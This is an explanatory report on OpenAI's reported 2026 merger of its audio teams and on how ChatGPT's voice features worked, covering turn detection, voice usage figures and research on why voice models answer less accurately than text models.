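# OpenAI's merger of its audio teams and the rebuilding of ChatGPT's voice for a planned device

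## How ChatGPT's voice worked before 2026

On 1 January 2026, the technology news site The Information reported that OpenAI had spent two months combining several internal teams to improve the audio models behind ChatGPT's voice, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI merges internal teams to fix audio AI accuracy gap*. OpenAI wanted better models for a planned device that people would operate mainly by talking. Current and former employees said the existing audio models were slower and less accurate than the company's text models.

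ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, runs on a large language model, which is a neural network trained on very large amounts of text to generate more. At first, people could only type to ChatGPT. OpenAI added speech in September 2023 and had built two kinds of voice feature by the time of the report. The older kind is a cascaded voice system, a chain of three models that turn speech into text, generate a reply, and turn the reply into speech. The newer kind, Advanced Voice Mode, uses a turn-based voice model, a single model that takes in and produces audio but replies only after it predicts that the user has finished.

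### The cascaded system

OpenAI's *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023) announced the cascaded version for paying subscribers, with a choice of five voices the company had made with professional actors. The following example shows what the chain does to a question. A user at a railway station says with a sour laugh, "Oh great, it's cancelled again. How else do I get to Leeds?" and a friend says "there's a bus" over the last few words.

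Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition system, first transcribes the recording. The transcript includes the user's words but not the laugh, and "Oh great" now reads like good news. The friend's remark may be missing, or it may appear in the middle of the question as if the user had said it, because a plain transcript does not record who is speaking.

The language model, at that time GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, then reads the transcript and writes an answer. It may well infer from "cancelled again" that the user is annoyed, but it receives only the words. OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) states that GPT-4 could not directly observe tone, background noise or multiple speakers.

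Finally, a speech synthesis model reads the written answer aloud. The user's voice never reaches this model either, so the model cannot match the user's mood. OpenAI said the chain could not produce laughter, singing or any expression of emotion.

The chain was also slow because each model had to wait for the one before it. OpenAI reported that the average latency, the time between the end of the user's speech and the start of the spoken reply, was 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. If the other two models were the same in both cases, the stronger language model alone added an average of 2.6 seconds per turn.

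The design stayed in use because almost any text model can go in the middle of the chain. OpenAI later called this feature Standard Voice Mode, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) demonstrates it running on GPT-5.5 Instant, a far newer language model. The mode was still slow in July 2026, when Agora, a company that sells real-time audio software and so has an interest in such comparisons, timed it at about five seconds per turn.

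### One model for the whole exchange

In May 2024, OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a single neural network it had trained on text, images and audio together to handle all inputs and outputs. Advanced Voice Mode was based on GPT-4o and remained ChatGPT's default voice feature until July 2026.

In the railway station example, the model receives the sound itself, including the sour laugh, the friend's voice and the station noise. It also produces sound directly, so it can answer in a sympathetic tone or with a laugh. A model may still make poor use of these sounds, but no transcription step removes them first.

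The design loses anything that happens out of turn, because the model works on one completed stretch of the user's speech at a time. If the friend mentions the bus while the model is reciting train times, the model cannot adjust the rest of its sentence in response. The system can either stop the reply and treat the remark as a new turn, or miss the remark entirely.

The published gain in speed was large. These are OpenAI's figures from May 2024, next to the usual gap between two people, which comes from Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, a review of research on conversation:

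| | Time before the reply starts |
| --- | --- |
| Cascaded system with GPT-4 | 5.4 s on average |
| Cascaded system with GPT-3.5 | 2.8 s on average |
| GPT-4o | 0.32 s on average, 0.232 s at best |
| Two people talking | about 0.2 s |

Measured human response times vary with the language and the method of measurement. The studies of English that Levinson and Torreira collected give averages from 236 to 480 milliseconds (ms), while a more recent study of 24 languages, cited in the review *Human turn-taking development*, found 59 ms. GPT-4o's advertised response time was close to a person's by any of these measures, unlike the cascaded system's.

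People still complained that Advanced Voice Mode interrupted them. The problem had more to do with how the system determined when to start speaking than with how fast the model could answer.

### Turn detection by silence

In older voice systems, a small separate program handled turn detection, which means deciding that a speaker has finished. OpenAI engineers Uberti and Malkani (2026) describe this program's role in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*. The large model could begin work only after the program guessed that the user had finished, so a late guess made the reply feel sluggish, while an early one cut the user off.

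OpenAI's guide for outside developers, *Voice activity detection (VAD)*, describes the default method, in which a detector continuously sorts incoming audio into speech and non-speech. Once non-speech has lasted for a set time, the system treats the turn as over and prompts the model to reply. The guide's example sets this time to 500 ms. *Triadic Multi-party Voice Activity Projection for Turn-taking in Spoken Dialogue Systems* (2025) gives the usual range as 500 to 1,000 ms. A second setting fixes how loud a sound must be to count as speech, which helps in noisy rooms.

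At first, outsiders could only infer that ChatGPT itself used the same method. Rudaz, Broth and Mlynář (2025), in *Everything Counts*, argued that it did, citing the developer documentation and users' complaints about being cut off after short pauses. OpenAI confirmed it in July 2026, writing that turn detection in such models was "based on silence" and that a brief pause or a background noise could be mistaken for the end of a turn.

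Suppose a user says "Find me a train to Leeds that gets in before", pauses for one second to remember when the meeting star, and then says "six". The silence threshold is 500 ms and the model needs 320 ms to start talking. Half a second into the pause, the detector marks the turn as finished and the model receives the incomplete sentence. The reply begins at 0.82 seconds, perhaps with a list of trains at all hours. When the user says "six" at 1.0 second, the detector registers speech and the system breaks off the reply. After another half-second of silence, the model receives only "six" as a new turn.

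The obvious fix is a longer threshold, but that delays the reply on every other turn. Call the threshold *T* and the model's own starting time *m*. The reply to a finished question arrives *T* + *m* after the last word, and the system treats every pause longer than *T* as an ending. With *T* at 1.2 seconds, the user can say "six" without being interrupted, but the answer to "What time is it?" takes 1.52 seconds to arrive. With *T* at 200 ms, the wait falls to 0.52 seconds, but the system starts interrupting at hesitations the speaker would hardly notice. Much below that, it would start to mistake ordinary consonants for endings. Levinson and Torreira note that the closure in a sound like "p" or "t" can produce up to 180 ms of silence in the middle of speech.

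Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off in *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?*, using six Turkish video calls that totalled just under two hours. They marked 578 places where a speaker had finished and 633 where the speaker paused and then continued. The median pause lasted 0.50 seconds, and a system with a 500 ms threshold would have treated 297 of the 633 pauses, nearly half, as endings. Reducing that share to 10% required a fixed threshold that added 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn. The sample covers only six speakers of one language, and the exact figures would differ elsewhere. The trade-off would remain, because people's pauses within a turn tend to be longer than the gaps between turns, by about 140 ms on average in one large comparison that Levinson and Torreira cite.

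The same arithmetic casts some doubt on the 320 ms figure in OpenAI's announcement. If the system waits 500 ms before it requests a reply, nobody can get an answer 320 ms after they stop talking. OpenAI did not say when it started timing, and the figure most likely leaves out the wait for silence. Later measurements of OpenAI's developer models, which are closely related to the ones in ChatGPT, were higher. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, measured 0.90 seconds for gpt-realtime-1.5, a model from February 2026. Its successor, GPT-Realtime-2, takes 1.12 seconds to produce its first audio at the lowest reasoning setting and 2.33 seconds at a high one, according to *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*. These measurements are of different models, so they do not refute the 2024 figure, but they are probably a better guide to the wait a user would notice.

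To keep the gaps between turns to 200 ms, listeners must predict how a sentence will end and prepare their answer while the other person is still talking. Levinson and Torreira estimate that a listener who waited for silence would need about 200 ms to recognise it and roughly 350 ms more to choose between even two prepared responses. That adds up to 550 ms, but 70 to 82% of real changes of speaker happen within 500 ms. Preparing a single word from scratch takes even longer, over 600 ms.

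Engineers have tried to give turn detectors a little of this ability. OpenAI offers developers a "semantic" mode, in which a classifier estimates from the user's words whether the sentence is complete. The system then waits longer after a trailing "ummm" than after a definite statement. That would help with the train to Leeds, since "gets in before" is plainly unfinished. It helps less when someone pauses after a complete clause and then adds to it, as people often do. In a simulation, Bayrak and colleagues combined a silence threshold with a language model they had trained for this purpose on Turkish conversation. The combination shortened the average delay by only about 0.09 seconds at the same rate of interruptions.

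### Backchannels and full-duplex speech

While a silence-based system is talking, any sound from the user can stop it. But much of what people say while someone else is talking is not an attempt to take over. They often use backchannels, short sounds such as "mhmm" that show attention without taking the turn. Levinson and Torreira analysed 348 American telephone conversations and found that about 30% of speaker changes involved some overlap, though both people were speaking at once for under 4% of the time. In a sample of 200 overlaps, 73% involved a backchannel or a brief word of agreement.

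Rudaz and colleagues filmed this habit in a conversation with Advanced Voice Mode. A French woman with macular degeneration, whom they call Emma, was using a voice assistant for the first time and wanted it to read her the newspaper. As it read, she responded with "oui", "d'accord" or "voilà", as one would to a person. Five times in a short stretch, the model stopped mid-phrase after one of these words, paused, and resumed reading, usually after congratulating her with something like "exactement!" It kept reading after one "oui", which she had whispered. After the fifth interruption, she twisted her mouth and clicked her tongue, as people do when they make a mistake. In another recording from the same study, friends learning a card game from ChatGPT held up fingers, mouthed words and whispered to one another so that the phone would not pick them up.

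The study is a close reading of a few scenes from 11 recordings, so it cannot show how often this happens. Two tests suggest it was common. Agora found that Advanced Voice Mode wrongly gave way in 22 of 60 trials designed to provoke a false interruption. Ray and colleagues scored gpt-realtime-1.5 at 6% for selectivity, their measure of how well a system ignores backchannels, coughs and remarks meant for somebody else. The same model scored 100% for responsiveness because it answered practically everything, whether or not anyone had spoken to it.

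Advanced Voice Mode also could not say "mhmm" itself during a user's long explanation, because it produced no sound until the user's turn was over. That requires a full-duplex model, which can listen and speak at the same time. The term comes from telecommunications, and *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks*, a July 2026 article in the newsletter The Batch, explains it by contrasting a telephone call with a walkie-talkie. Some writers use it more loosely. Ray and colleagues call all the systems in their test full-duplex because audio can flow both ways at once, although those systems still rely on voice activity detection to take turns. In the stricter sense, ChatGPT had no full-duplex model until OpenAI released GPT-Live in July 2026.

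## What The Information reported on 1 January 2026

Stephanie Palazzolo based her story for The Information on interviews with unnamed people, including current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI declined to comment, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Debuts Audio AI Models Ahead of New Personal Devices*. The story is behind a paywall, so most readers learned of it through other outlets. Christoffel's *OpenAI device will be ‘audio-based’ with new ChatGPT models, per report*, written for the Apple news site 9to5Mac, has the longest direct quotations from it. The Star's *OpenAI may want users to start interacting with AI*, reprinted from the business magazine Inc., includes some details he left out, including two of the three names. TMTPost's short item *OpenAI Steps Up Audio AI Development Ahead of First Hardware Device Launch* (2026) covers the difference between the voice and text models.

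### The claims and their sources

The claims do not all rest on the same people:

| Claim | Who made it | Where the detail appears |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI was improving its audio models to prepare for a personal device | One person with knowledge of the effort | Christoffel |
| People would operate the device largely by audio | Three people with knowledge of the device | Christoffel |
| OpenAI had combined several engineering, product and research teams over the past two months | Unspecified sources | The Star, TMTPost |
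| Spoken and typed answers in ChatGPT came from different models | Unspecified sources | TMTPost |
| The voice model was less accurate and slower | Current and former employees, or "OpenAI researchers", depending on the retelling | The Decoder, TMTPost |
| A new architecture gave more natural, emotive speech and more accurate, in-depth answers | The one person with knowledge of the effort | Christoffel |
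| The new model would speak while the user spoke and handle interruptions better | The same person | Christoffel |
| OpenAI aimed to release the model in the first quarter of 2026 | No separate source; the sentence follows that person's claims | Christoffel |
| Few ChatGPT users used voice | One former employee | The Star |

Everything specific about the new model came from one person, though some retellings make the sourcing look broader. The Star credits the description of the architecture to The Information's "sources", in the plural. TMTPost first cites three people and then repeatedly attributes claims to "the sources", but in the passage Christoffel quotes, those three people confirm only the device's reliance on audio. The number of outlets that carried the story doesn't make it more reliable, since they were all repeating one article.

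The single source turned out to be well informed. OpenAI released GPT-Live in July 2026 instead of the first quarter, but it can listen while it speaks and copes better with interruptions. OpenAI also confirmed part of the complaint about the old models. At the launch, executives acknowledged that the lack of access to the newest text models had limited voice users, according to Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026).

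The word "architecture" is harder to check. In machine learning it usually means the structure of a neural network, but it can also mean the layout of a whole system. The two architectural changes OpenAI later described in GPT-Live were its full-duplex design and delegation, in which the voice model passes a hard question to a stronger text model that works in the background. Either a better voice model or delegation could have produced the "more accurate, in-depth answers" that Palazzolo's source promised. The quoted passages do not mention a second model, so it is unclear whether OpenAI had already settled on delegation by the end of 2025.

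It is also unclear how formal the merger was. In the wording The Star quotes, OpenAI had "unified several engineering, product and research teams around the goal" of better audio for its devices. That could mean one new department under one manager, or several departments that kept their own managers and took on a shared project. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI "merges" the teams, and TMTPost wrote that it had "consolidated" them. Both words suggest a single department more strongly than the original wording does.

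The quoted passages and the retellings do not identify the teams, give a headcount or budget, or measure how far voice trailed text. Outside tests now offer some evidence on the gap between voice and text. The Information later reported that more than 200 people were working on OpenAI's family of devices, but that figure describes the hardware effort, not the size of the audio group.

### Errors in the retellings

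The most consequential error was in Shafaq News, which worked from TechCrunch's summary of the original and wrote that OpenAI expected the device by early 2026. Palazzolo had reported that the device was about a year away, which meant around the start of 2027. Shafaq News probably confused the device with the audio model, which was expected in early 2026. Some headlines were also misleading. PYMNTS announced that OpenAI "debuts" audio models, when the company had released nothing, and *Rumor* ran Abdullahi (2026) under a headline that the device would arrive "very soon", although his text put it about a year away.

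Several outlets also described the device more definitely than Palazzolo had. She reported that OpenAI had discussed ideas for a family of products, including glasses and a smart speaker without a display. Abdullahi added a pen-like gadget, which he took from other reports and marked as unconfirmed. Readers who saw only a summary of his piece could easily have thought the pen came from The Information's report. The Information later reported that a speaker would come first.

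Christoffel made a different overstatement when he wrote that the products would be "entirely audio-focused". He had just quoted the phrase "largely audio-based", which doesn't rule out a camera on a device controlled by speech. According to The Star's account of the same report, researchers said in a staff presentation in summer 2025 that the first device would take in its surroundings through both audio and video.

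heise online's *OpenAI focuses on audio AI* attributed the slowness to a text model having to pass its answer to a second model, which turns it into speech. This fairly describes the older cascaded system, but ChatGPT's default in January 2026 was Advanced Voice Mode, which had no such handover. heise online also described the audio team as growing, while The Information reported that OpenAI was combining existing teams. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI plans to launch new audio model in the first quarter* (2026) raised the possibility of a move away from the transformer, the standard design for language models, and of AI-generated music and a small model that could run on the device itself. None of this came from Palazzolo's sources.

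### Who leads the audio work

Kundan Kumar led the effort, according to the report. He was a researcher OpenAI had recruited from Character.AI, which makes chatbots with invented personalities. The Star names two other central figures: Ben Newhouse, who led product research, and Jackie Shannon, a product manager for ChatGPT. None of the retellings names a head of engineering.

Before Kumar, Alexis Conneau led the research team behind ChatGPT's voice until he left in September 2024 to found WaveForms, a voice AI company, as Fortune (2024) reported. It is not clear who held the job between his departure and the reported merger.

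Later sources name different people, mostly in different jobs:

- Atty Eleti spoke to reporters at the July 2026 launch as product lead for ChatGPT Voice, according to Axios.
- Justin Uberti was Head of Realtime AI by September 2026, when he gave an interview for InfoQ's *OpenAI Details GPT-Live’s Architecture for Continuous Stateful Voice Interaction* (2026). A month earlier he and Zahan Malkani had signed OpenAI's engineering post on GPT-Live with the generic title of "Members of Technical Staff".

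OpenAI's launch announcement and engineering post mentioned none of the three people The Information had named in January. The evidence doesn't show that Eleti replaced Shannon or that Uberti replaced Kumar, since a company can have both a product manager and a product lead, and the head of a real-time systems group need not run the research that trains the models. Kumar may well still lead that research. As of December 2026, public sources support naming Eleti as product lead and Uberti as head of real-time AI, but none has confirmed who leads the research since January.

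### Why OpenAI might combine the teams

The reported reason for the merger is that OpenAI wanted better audio models for its future devices and its researchers thought the existing ones were not good enough. PYMNTS adds that many AI researchers, including some working on the first device, expected people to talk to such products because speech is more natural than using a screen. Weak audio would affect nearly everything an owner tried to do with a device that had no display, whereas chatbot users can type instead.

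This explains why OpenAI put more effort into audio, but not why it combined its research, product and engineering teams. The retellings give no reason for the merger, and the explanation here is an inference from what OpenAI's engineers later wrote about GPT-Live.

The model might say "mhmm" while a user is explaining a complicated train journey. Researchers have to train it to choose a good moment, and engineers have to deliver the sound promptly, because an "mhmm" that arrives a second late may overlap the user's next question. Uberti and Malkani explain that the earlier system could tolerate some variation in when a block of audio arrived, whereas the new one has to deliver every small slice of sound on schedule. The product also has to show the conversation as text, where giving the "mhmm" its own message would split the user's explanation in two. Uberti and Malkani say that a brief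 acknowledgement often should not appear as a separate message, while a substantial interjection often should.

A team that worked on only one of these problems could easily have made another worse. A research group might have trained a model that worked well in the laboratory but stuttered on OpenAI's servers, and the server engineers could not have designed for continuous audio without knowing what the model needed. Uberti and Malkani describe spending six months reworking how the servers run the model, keep track of a long conversation, and carry sound to and from the user. Uberti told InfoQ that his group also had to rethink how to feed voice data to the safety systems.

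Cost was another reason for the teams to work together, because the product decision about which customers would get the new models depended on engineering. Axios notes that voice usually takes more computation than text, and OpenAI said it could offer the models to free users because the cost of running them had fallen far enough.

Uberti also said, however, that his group kept only the audio and the voice model on the fast path. It moved everything else, including delegation and saving the conversation, behind a boundary where a delay could not interrupt the speech. He said this made those pieces much easier to improve in isolation. Close cooperation was probably most valuable early on, when the teams had to agree on where to put that boundary.

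The timing loosely fits this reading. The six months of work on the servers began in early January 2026, just after the reported merger, if they ended with the July launch, or in early February if they ended when the engineering post was published in August. But Uberti and Malkani don't mention a merger, and OpenAI could have had more ordinary motives, such as settling who was in charge or keeping up with competitors. According to PYMNTS, the January report listed Google, Amazon, Meta and Apple as developing their own AI devices.

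### How many people talk to ChatGPT

Better models would not be enough if people preferred to type. A former employee told The Information that relatively few ChatGPT users used its voice features. The Star's paraphrase was that customers "barely use" them. The retellings give no number and do not specify whether the former employee meant people who had never tried voice or those who used it only occasionally.

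On 8 July 2026, the day it launched GPT-Live, OpenAI said that more than 150 million people a week were talking to ChatGPT "using features like Voice and Dictation". Because the figure came out on launch day, it describes use of the older voice features, so it is a reasonable but late check on the former employee's claim.

ChatGPT's 150 million voice users in July were about 15% of its weekly users, or roughly one in seven. This uses The Information's report on 28 July that ChatGPT was close to 1 billion weekly users. Three days later OpenAI announced that it had passed 1 billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). OpenAI's September figure of about 1.2 billion weekly users, reported in Polish by Press.pl's *OpenAI*, would give 12.5%, but the July total is fairer because ChatGPT grew quickly over the summer.

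Adam Fry, who leads OpenAI's consumer products, has given newer figures. In an early November interview with the newsletter Big Technology, he said voice had 250 million weekly users and ChatGPT as a whole had 1.2 billion, according to a summary in ClawBeat's *OpenAI* (2026).

| Weekly users of voice, including dictation | Weekly users of ChatGPT | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 150 million (July) | 1.2 billion (September) | 12.5% |
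| 150 million (July) | about 1 billion (late July) | about 15% |
| 250 million (November) | 1.2 billion (November) | about 21% |

The November share may be slightly too high. OpenAI had already announced 1.2 billion users in September, and if Fry was repeating that number, the true total had probably grown by the time he spoke. But voice still seems to have grown faster than ChatGPT itself. If it had grown only as fast as the total since July, it would have had about 180 million users by November. GPT-Live is an obvious possible explanation for the difference, but Fry's figures don't show how much of it came from a rise in dictation instead.

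The main problem with all of these shares is that they include people who only dictate, meaning they speak a message instead of typing it and can read the answer on the screen without hearing ChatGPT's voice. OpenAI has not said how many of the 150 million did only that. If half did, about 7.5% of users held a spoken conversation in a given week in July; if four-fifths did, the share was 3%. Someone who asked for one weather forecast also counts the same in a weekly figure as someone who practised Spanish for an hour every day.

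OpenAI's figures are therefore consistent with the former employee's claim but do not confirm it. Most people who used ChatGPT in a given week did not speak to it. Even fewer had a spoken conversation with it, though how many fewer is unknown.

Poor quality may explain only some of this. Christoffel wrote that he never used voice mode, though not necessarily because of its limitations. He was rarely alone, and typing suited him better around other people. A more accurate model that interrupts less would not change that, and a device that people operate mainly by talking would have the same problem.

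## How far voice models trailed text models in accuracy and speed

Before The Information reported employees' complaints that OpenAI's audio models trailed its text models, outside researchers had measured the difference in accuracy and speed. They tested the models OpenAI sells to developers, not ChatGPT.

The voice-text gap, the difference in accuracy between answering by voice and answering in text, is measured in two ways. One compares a company's best text model with its best voice model to show how much accuracy a user loses by talking instead of typing. In late 2025 that loss was about 40 percentage points on hard questions. But the two models may differ in age, reasoning time and access to web search, so this comparison doesn't show how much of the loss comes from the audio. To measure that, researchers give one model the same question as text and as a recording. The loss then ranges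 from under 1 point to almost 60, depending on the model and the task.

### The best text model against the best voice model

About three months before The Information's report, *Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared voice and text models on a benchmark called VERA. The researchers started with about 22,000 questions from five existing text benchmarks. A language model discarded questions that needed a diagram or gave the listener too much to remember, and rewrote the rest for speech, changing "2024" to "twenty twenty-four", for example. A speech synthesiser then read the remaining 2,931 questions aloud.

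They define the gap for a set of tasks *T* as

gap(*T*) = E[*P*text(*t*) − *P*voice(*t*)]

where *t* is a task from the set, the two *P*s are the best accuracy that text and voice models can achieve on it, and E is the average over all the tasks. Nobody knows the best achievable accuracy, so in practice the researchers used the scores of actual models. Their main comparison subtracts the score of GPT-realtime, OpenAI's voice model for developers, from that of GPT-5, then the company's leading text model, at its low reasoning setting:

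| Track | Task | Questions | GPT-5, text | GPT-realtime, voice | Gap in points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Context | Find a particular passage in a long conversation | 548 | 80.8% | 9.3% | 71.5 |
| Math | Solve problems from a US school competition | 115 | 74.8% | 6.1% | 68.7 |
| Science | Answer graduate-level science questions | 161 | 42.2% | 13.0% | 29.2 |
| Factual | Recall a short fact | 1,000 | 48.3% | 27.4% | 20.9 |
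| Web | Track down an obscure fact online | 1,107 | 12.3% | 0.8% | 11.5 |
| Average of the tracks | | 2,931 | 51.7% | 11.3% | 40.4 |

The average gives each track equal weight. If every question counted equally, the gap would be about 29 points, because the two largest tracks have the smallest differences.

The largest gap, in the Context track, probably has little to do with understanding speech, because the models received the long conversation as a written document and only the question, about four seconds long, was audio. The smallest gap, in the Web track, is small only because GPT-5 also did badly, though it still found about 15 times as many answers as GPT-realtime.

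The researchers tested 12 voice configurations: GPT-realtime, commercial services from Google and Amazon, eight configurations of open models such as Qwen2-Audio and Moshi, and their own cascaded system, LiveAnswer. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash audio model averaged 10.3%, and Amazon's service and the open models scored between 0.3% and 5.9%. Only LiveAnswer did better than GPT-realtime, averaging 27.0%. It used GPT-5 to solve the problem and a faster model to narrate the solution, but took 10.5 seconds to make its first sound. Its 0.2% score in the Context track looks like a malfunction, which the researchers also suspect. Without that track, LiveAnswer averaged 33.7% and GPT-5 in text averaged 44.4%.

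The comparison was unfair to GPT-realtime in one respect, because the text models could search the web and it could not. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash allows a fairer comparison because both its text and audio versions had web search, and the text version still led by 29.3 points. Lin and colleagues call their work a diagnosis of existing systems and not a controlled experiment, which seems right. VERA supports the claim that voice models were much less accurate in late 2025, but it can't show why.

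On speed, VERA's results only partly support the employees. GPT-realtime took an average of 2.69 seconds to produce its first sound. The older text model GPT-4o began writing after 1.04 seconds, but GPT-5 needed 4.54 seconds at its low reasoning setting and 35.9 seconds at its high one. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, lists a time closer to GPT-4o's in its *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, at 0.98 seconds for the realtime model OpenAI released in August 2025. The voice model may therefore have been slower than a quick text model, but it was faster than the reasoning models, which were far more accurate. Spoken answers also take time to hear. At about 173 words a minute, the speaking rate of VERA's recordings, a 150-word answer lasts 52 seconds, and the user can't skim it.

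### An older model behind the voice

Much of the 40-point gap on VERA between GPT-realtime and GPT-5 comes from the difference between generations of text models rather than from speech. GPT-4o averaged 16.5% in text, only 5.2 points above GPT-realtime and 35.2 points below GPT-5, so nearly nine-tenths of the gap lies between the two text models.

Ray and colleagues found the same pattern in March 2026 with a very different test. Their 278 tasks are simulated customer-service calls in which the system has to alter a database to change a booking or fix a billing problem. They report pass@1, the share of tasks a system completes correctly on the first attempt. GPT-5 scored 85% in text, and OpenAI's voice model scored 49% with clean audio. But GPT-4.1, a text model that doesn't reason before it answers, scored only 54%.

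On retail tasks, GPT-5 scored 81%, GPT-4.1 76% and the OpenAI voice model 71%. On telecom tasks, they scored 90%, 34% and 28% respectively. The voice model was within six points of GPT-4.1 on both, and it fell far behind GPT-5 only on telecom tasks, where GPT-4.1 did too.

These tests used developer models, but ChatGPT's voice mode had the same problem. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), who tried GPT-Live before its release, wrote that the previous voice mode ran on a "GPT-4o era model" whose knowledge ended in 2024. He had mostly stopped using it because it was too old and weak to be a good brainstorming partner. OpenAI's executives said much the same at GPT-Live's launch.

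GPT-5 had newer training than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and unlike them, it reasoned before answering. These comparisons don't separate the effects of those two differences. A voice model with newer training but no time to reason might have closed only part of the gap.

Voice trailed text even when both used GPT-4o, so the model's age also can't explain the whole gap. Artificial Analysis' *Evaluating Audio Reasoning with Big Bench Audio* (2024) describes a test of 1,000 short logic, navigation and counting puzzles. GPT-4o answered 92% correctly when the question and answer were both text. The score fell to 74% when the question was text and the answer was speech, and to 66% when both were speech. The versions of GPT-4o were not identical, so these differences are approximate, but they suggest that producing speech reduced accuracy more than processing spoken questions did. A cascaded system, which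 used the text version of GPT-4o between speech recognition and speech synthesis, lost very little accuracy.

### One model, given the same question as speech and as text

OpenAI doesn't let outsiders inspect its models, so studies of what causes the gap between voice and text models mostly use small open ones. Many of these start as text models. Developers add an encoder, which turns a recording into vectors (lists of numbers), and train the text model to accept them in place of written words. Researchers can then ask the same model the same question in speech and in text.

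In *Understanding the Modality Gap*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built eight such models from four text models, using two training methods for each, and tested them on 4,947 questions in both written and spoken form. On average, the new models scored about 25 points lower on spoken questions than the original text models did on written ones. Training accounted for 8.79 points of this gap, because it made the models worse even at written questions. The other 16.46 points were the difference between the trained models' scores on written and spoken questions.

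Hsu, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on four existing open models in *Geometric Alignment without Functional Equivalence*, first published in March and revised in October. They scored each question 1 or 0 in text and in speech, then averaged the difference. The gap varied by model and by test. On a general knowledge test, it ranged from 3.25 points for Qwen2.5-Omni to almost 59 for LLaMA-Omni. On a set of reasoning puzzles, Qwen2.5-Omni's gap was larger, at 12.8 points, while Qwen2-Audio's was 2.2, compared with 43 on the knowledge test.

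The loss varied widely between types of puzzle. Qwen2.5-Omni did equally well in both forms on puzzles that asked whether a set of directions led back to the start. But its accuracy fell from 89.6% to 52.0%, barely better than guessing, on puzzles that chain together claims about who is lying. A short example might be "Ann tells the truth. Bob says Ann lies. Carl says Bob lies. Does Carl tell the truth?"

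These questions all mean the same thing whether read or heard. Models did better with audio when the answer depended on things like stress, intonation or background sound. On a test that included such questions, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 34.3 points higher with the recording than with text alone, though part of the difference came from how it formatted its answers.

### What happens to the words in the audio

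Misheard words explain only some of these losses. In one of Xiang and colleagues' examples, a model took "Brittany" for "Britain" and answered the wrong question. But the recordings of Hsu and colleagues' puzzles were clear enough that an ordinary speech recogniser got fewer than 5% of the words wrong in a sample. Ray and colleagues looked at calls that text models handled correctly but most voice models failed, even with clean audio. Human raters traced 13 of the 43 failures to the voice model's logic and 10 to its transcription.

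Hsu and colleagues looked for the problem inside the models by comparing the vectors for spoken and written versions of a question at each of the layers that process the input. In Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o, the two versions became similar in the middle layers, which suggests that the models had recovered much of the meaning from the sound. The versions diverged again in the last layers, where the models form an answer. On questions that the models got right only in writing, they favored the correct answer less strongly in those last layers when the question was spoken. In Qwen2-Audio, the two versions never matched closely in the middle layers, so its problem seems to start earlier.

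One reason may be that speech spreads information over more tokens, the units a language model processes. A written word takes up one or a few tokens, but a spoken word can take up many more. A mechanism called attention determines how much each token contributes to a model's answer. In the last layers of Qwen2.5-Omni, 90% of the attention was spread over 3.74 times as many tokens when the question was spoken as when it was written.

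The researchers tested this idea in two ways. First, they altered the model so that its attention in those layers concentrated on fewer speech tokens. This made it favour one answer more strongly, but not necessarily the right one. They also played the recordings at 1.2 times their original speed, which packs the same words into fewer tokens. That corrected 61 of the 178 errors the model made only with speech, which suggests that spreading words over more tokens causes some errors. But overall accuracy rose by only 2.2 points, so the faster playback must also have spoiled many answers that had been right.

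Xiang and colleagues also tried to repair the vectors directly. They rotated the vectors of the three speech tokens that matched their written counterparts least well, so that they pointed in the same direction as the text. Three of the four models they tried this on improved by 1.6 to 5.1 points, and the fourth got 3.6 points worse.

*Entity Binding Failures in Speech LLM Reasoning* (2026), by four of the researchers behind the layer study, argues that the gap comes mainly from logic problems in which the model must keep track of several named people or things. The encoder merges neighbouring slices of sound to save space, which blurs the boundaries between words. If "Ann" and "Bob" blur together, the model can easily attach a claim to the wrong person. That would explain the collapse on the lying puzzles, where one such mistake reverses the answer. As a remedy, the researchers have the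 model write down the names before it starts reasoning.

Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side*, took this idea further in May 2026. Their encoder produces a written transcript of the whole question, along with vectors that capture how the person said it. The language model receives the transcript as ordinary text, preceded by a single vector that summarises the speaker's emotion, accent and other vocal qualities. The researchers then trained it to answer as the original text model would. They call the system TextPro-SLM and compared it with two strong open speech models. The figures are the points each model lost with speech, compared with the text model it was built from:

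| Test | TextPro-SLM | Qwen2.5-Omni | Kimi-Audio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of six easier tests | 0.7 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| Elementary maths | 0.7 | 7.9 | 16.1 |
| High school maths | 3.5 | 18.7 | 21.6 |
| College maths | 10.9 | 32.6 | 50.0 |
| Average of the maths tests | 5.0 | 19.7 | 29.2 |

The average loss of 0.7 points on the easier tests makes the method look slightly better than it is, because it combines a loss of 4.2 points on one test with small gains on two others. Even so, the method nearly eliminates the loss in accuracy from spoken questions when they need little reasoning. This is good evidence that the form in which speech reaches the language model causes much of the loss. A plain cascaded system with the same text model lost 4.3 points on these tests, so using a transcript was not enough by itself. The training also mattered, since the gap grew to 13.3 points when the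 researchers left out the part that taught the model to imitate the original.

All three models lost more accuracy as the maths got harder. TextPro-SLM answered only in text, so these results don't include any accuracy a model might lose by speaking its answers.

### Speaking before the reasoning is done

A text model can work through a problem, find a mistake and start again before it shows the user anything. A voice model has less freedom to do this because people expect a quick reply and have already heard whatever it has said. Lin and colleagues compare writing to drafting, and speaking to performing live.

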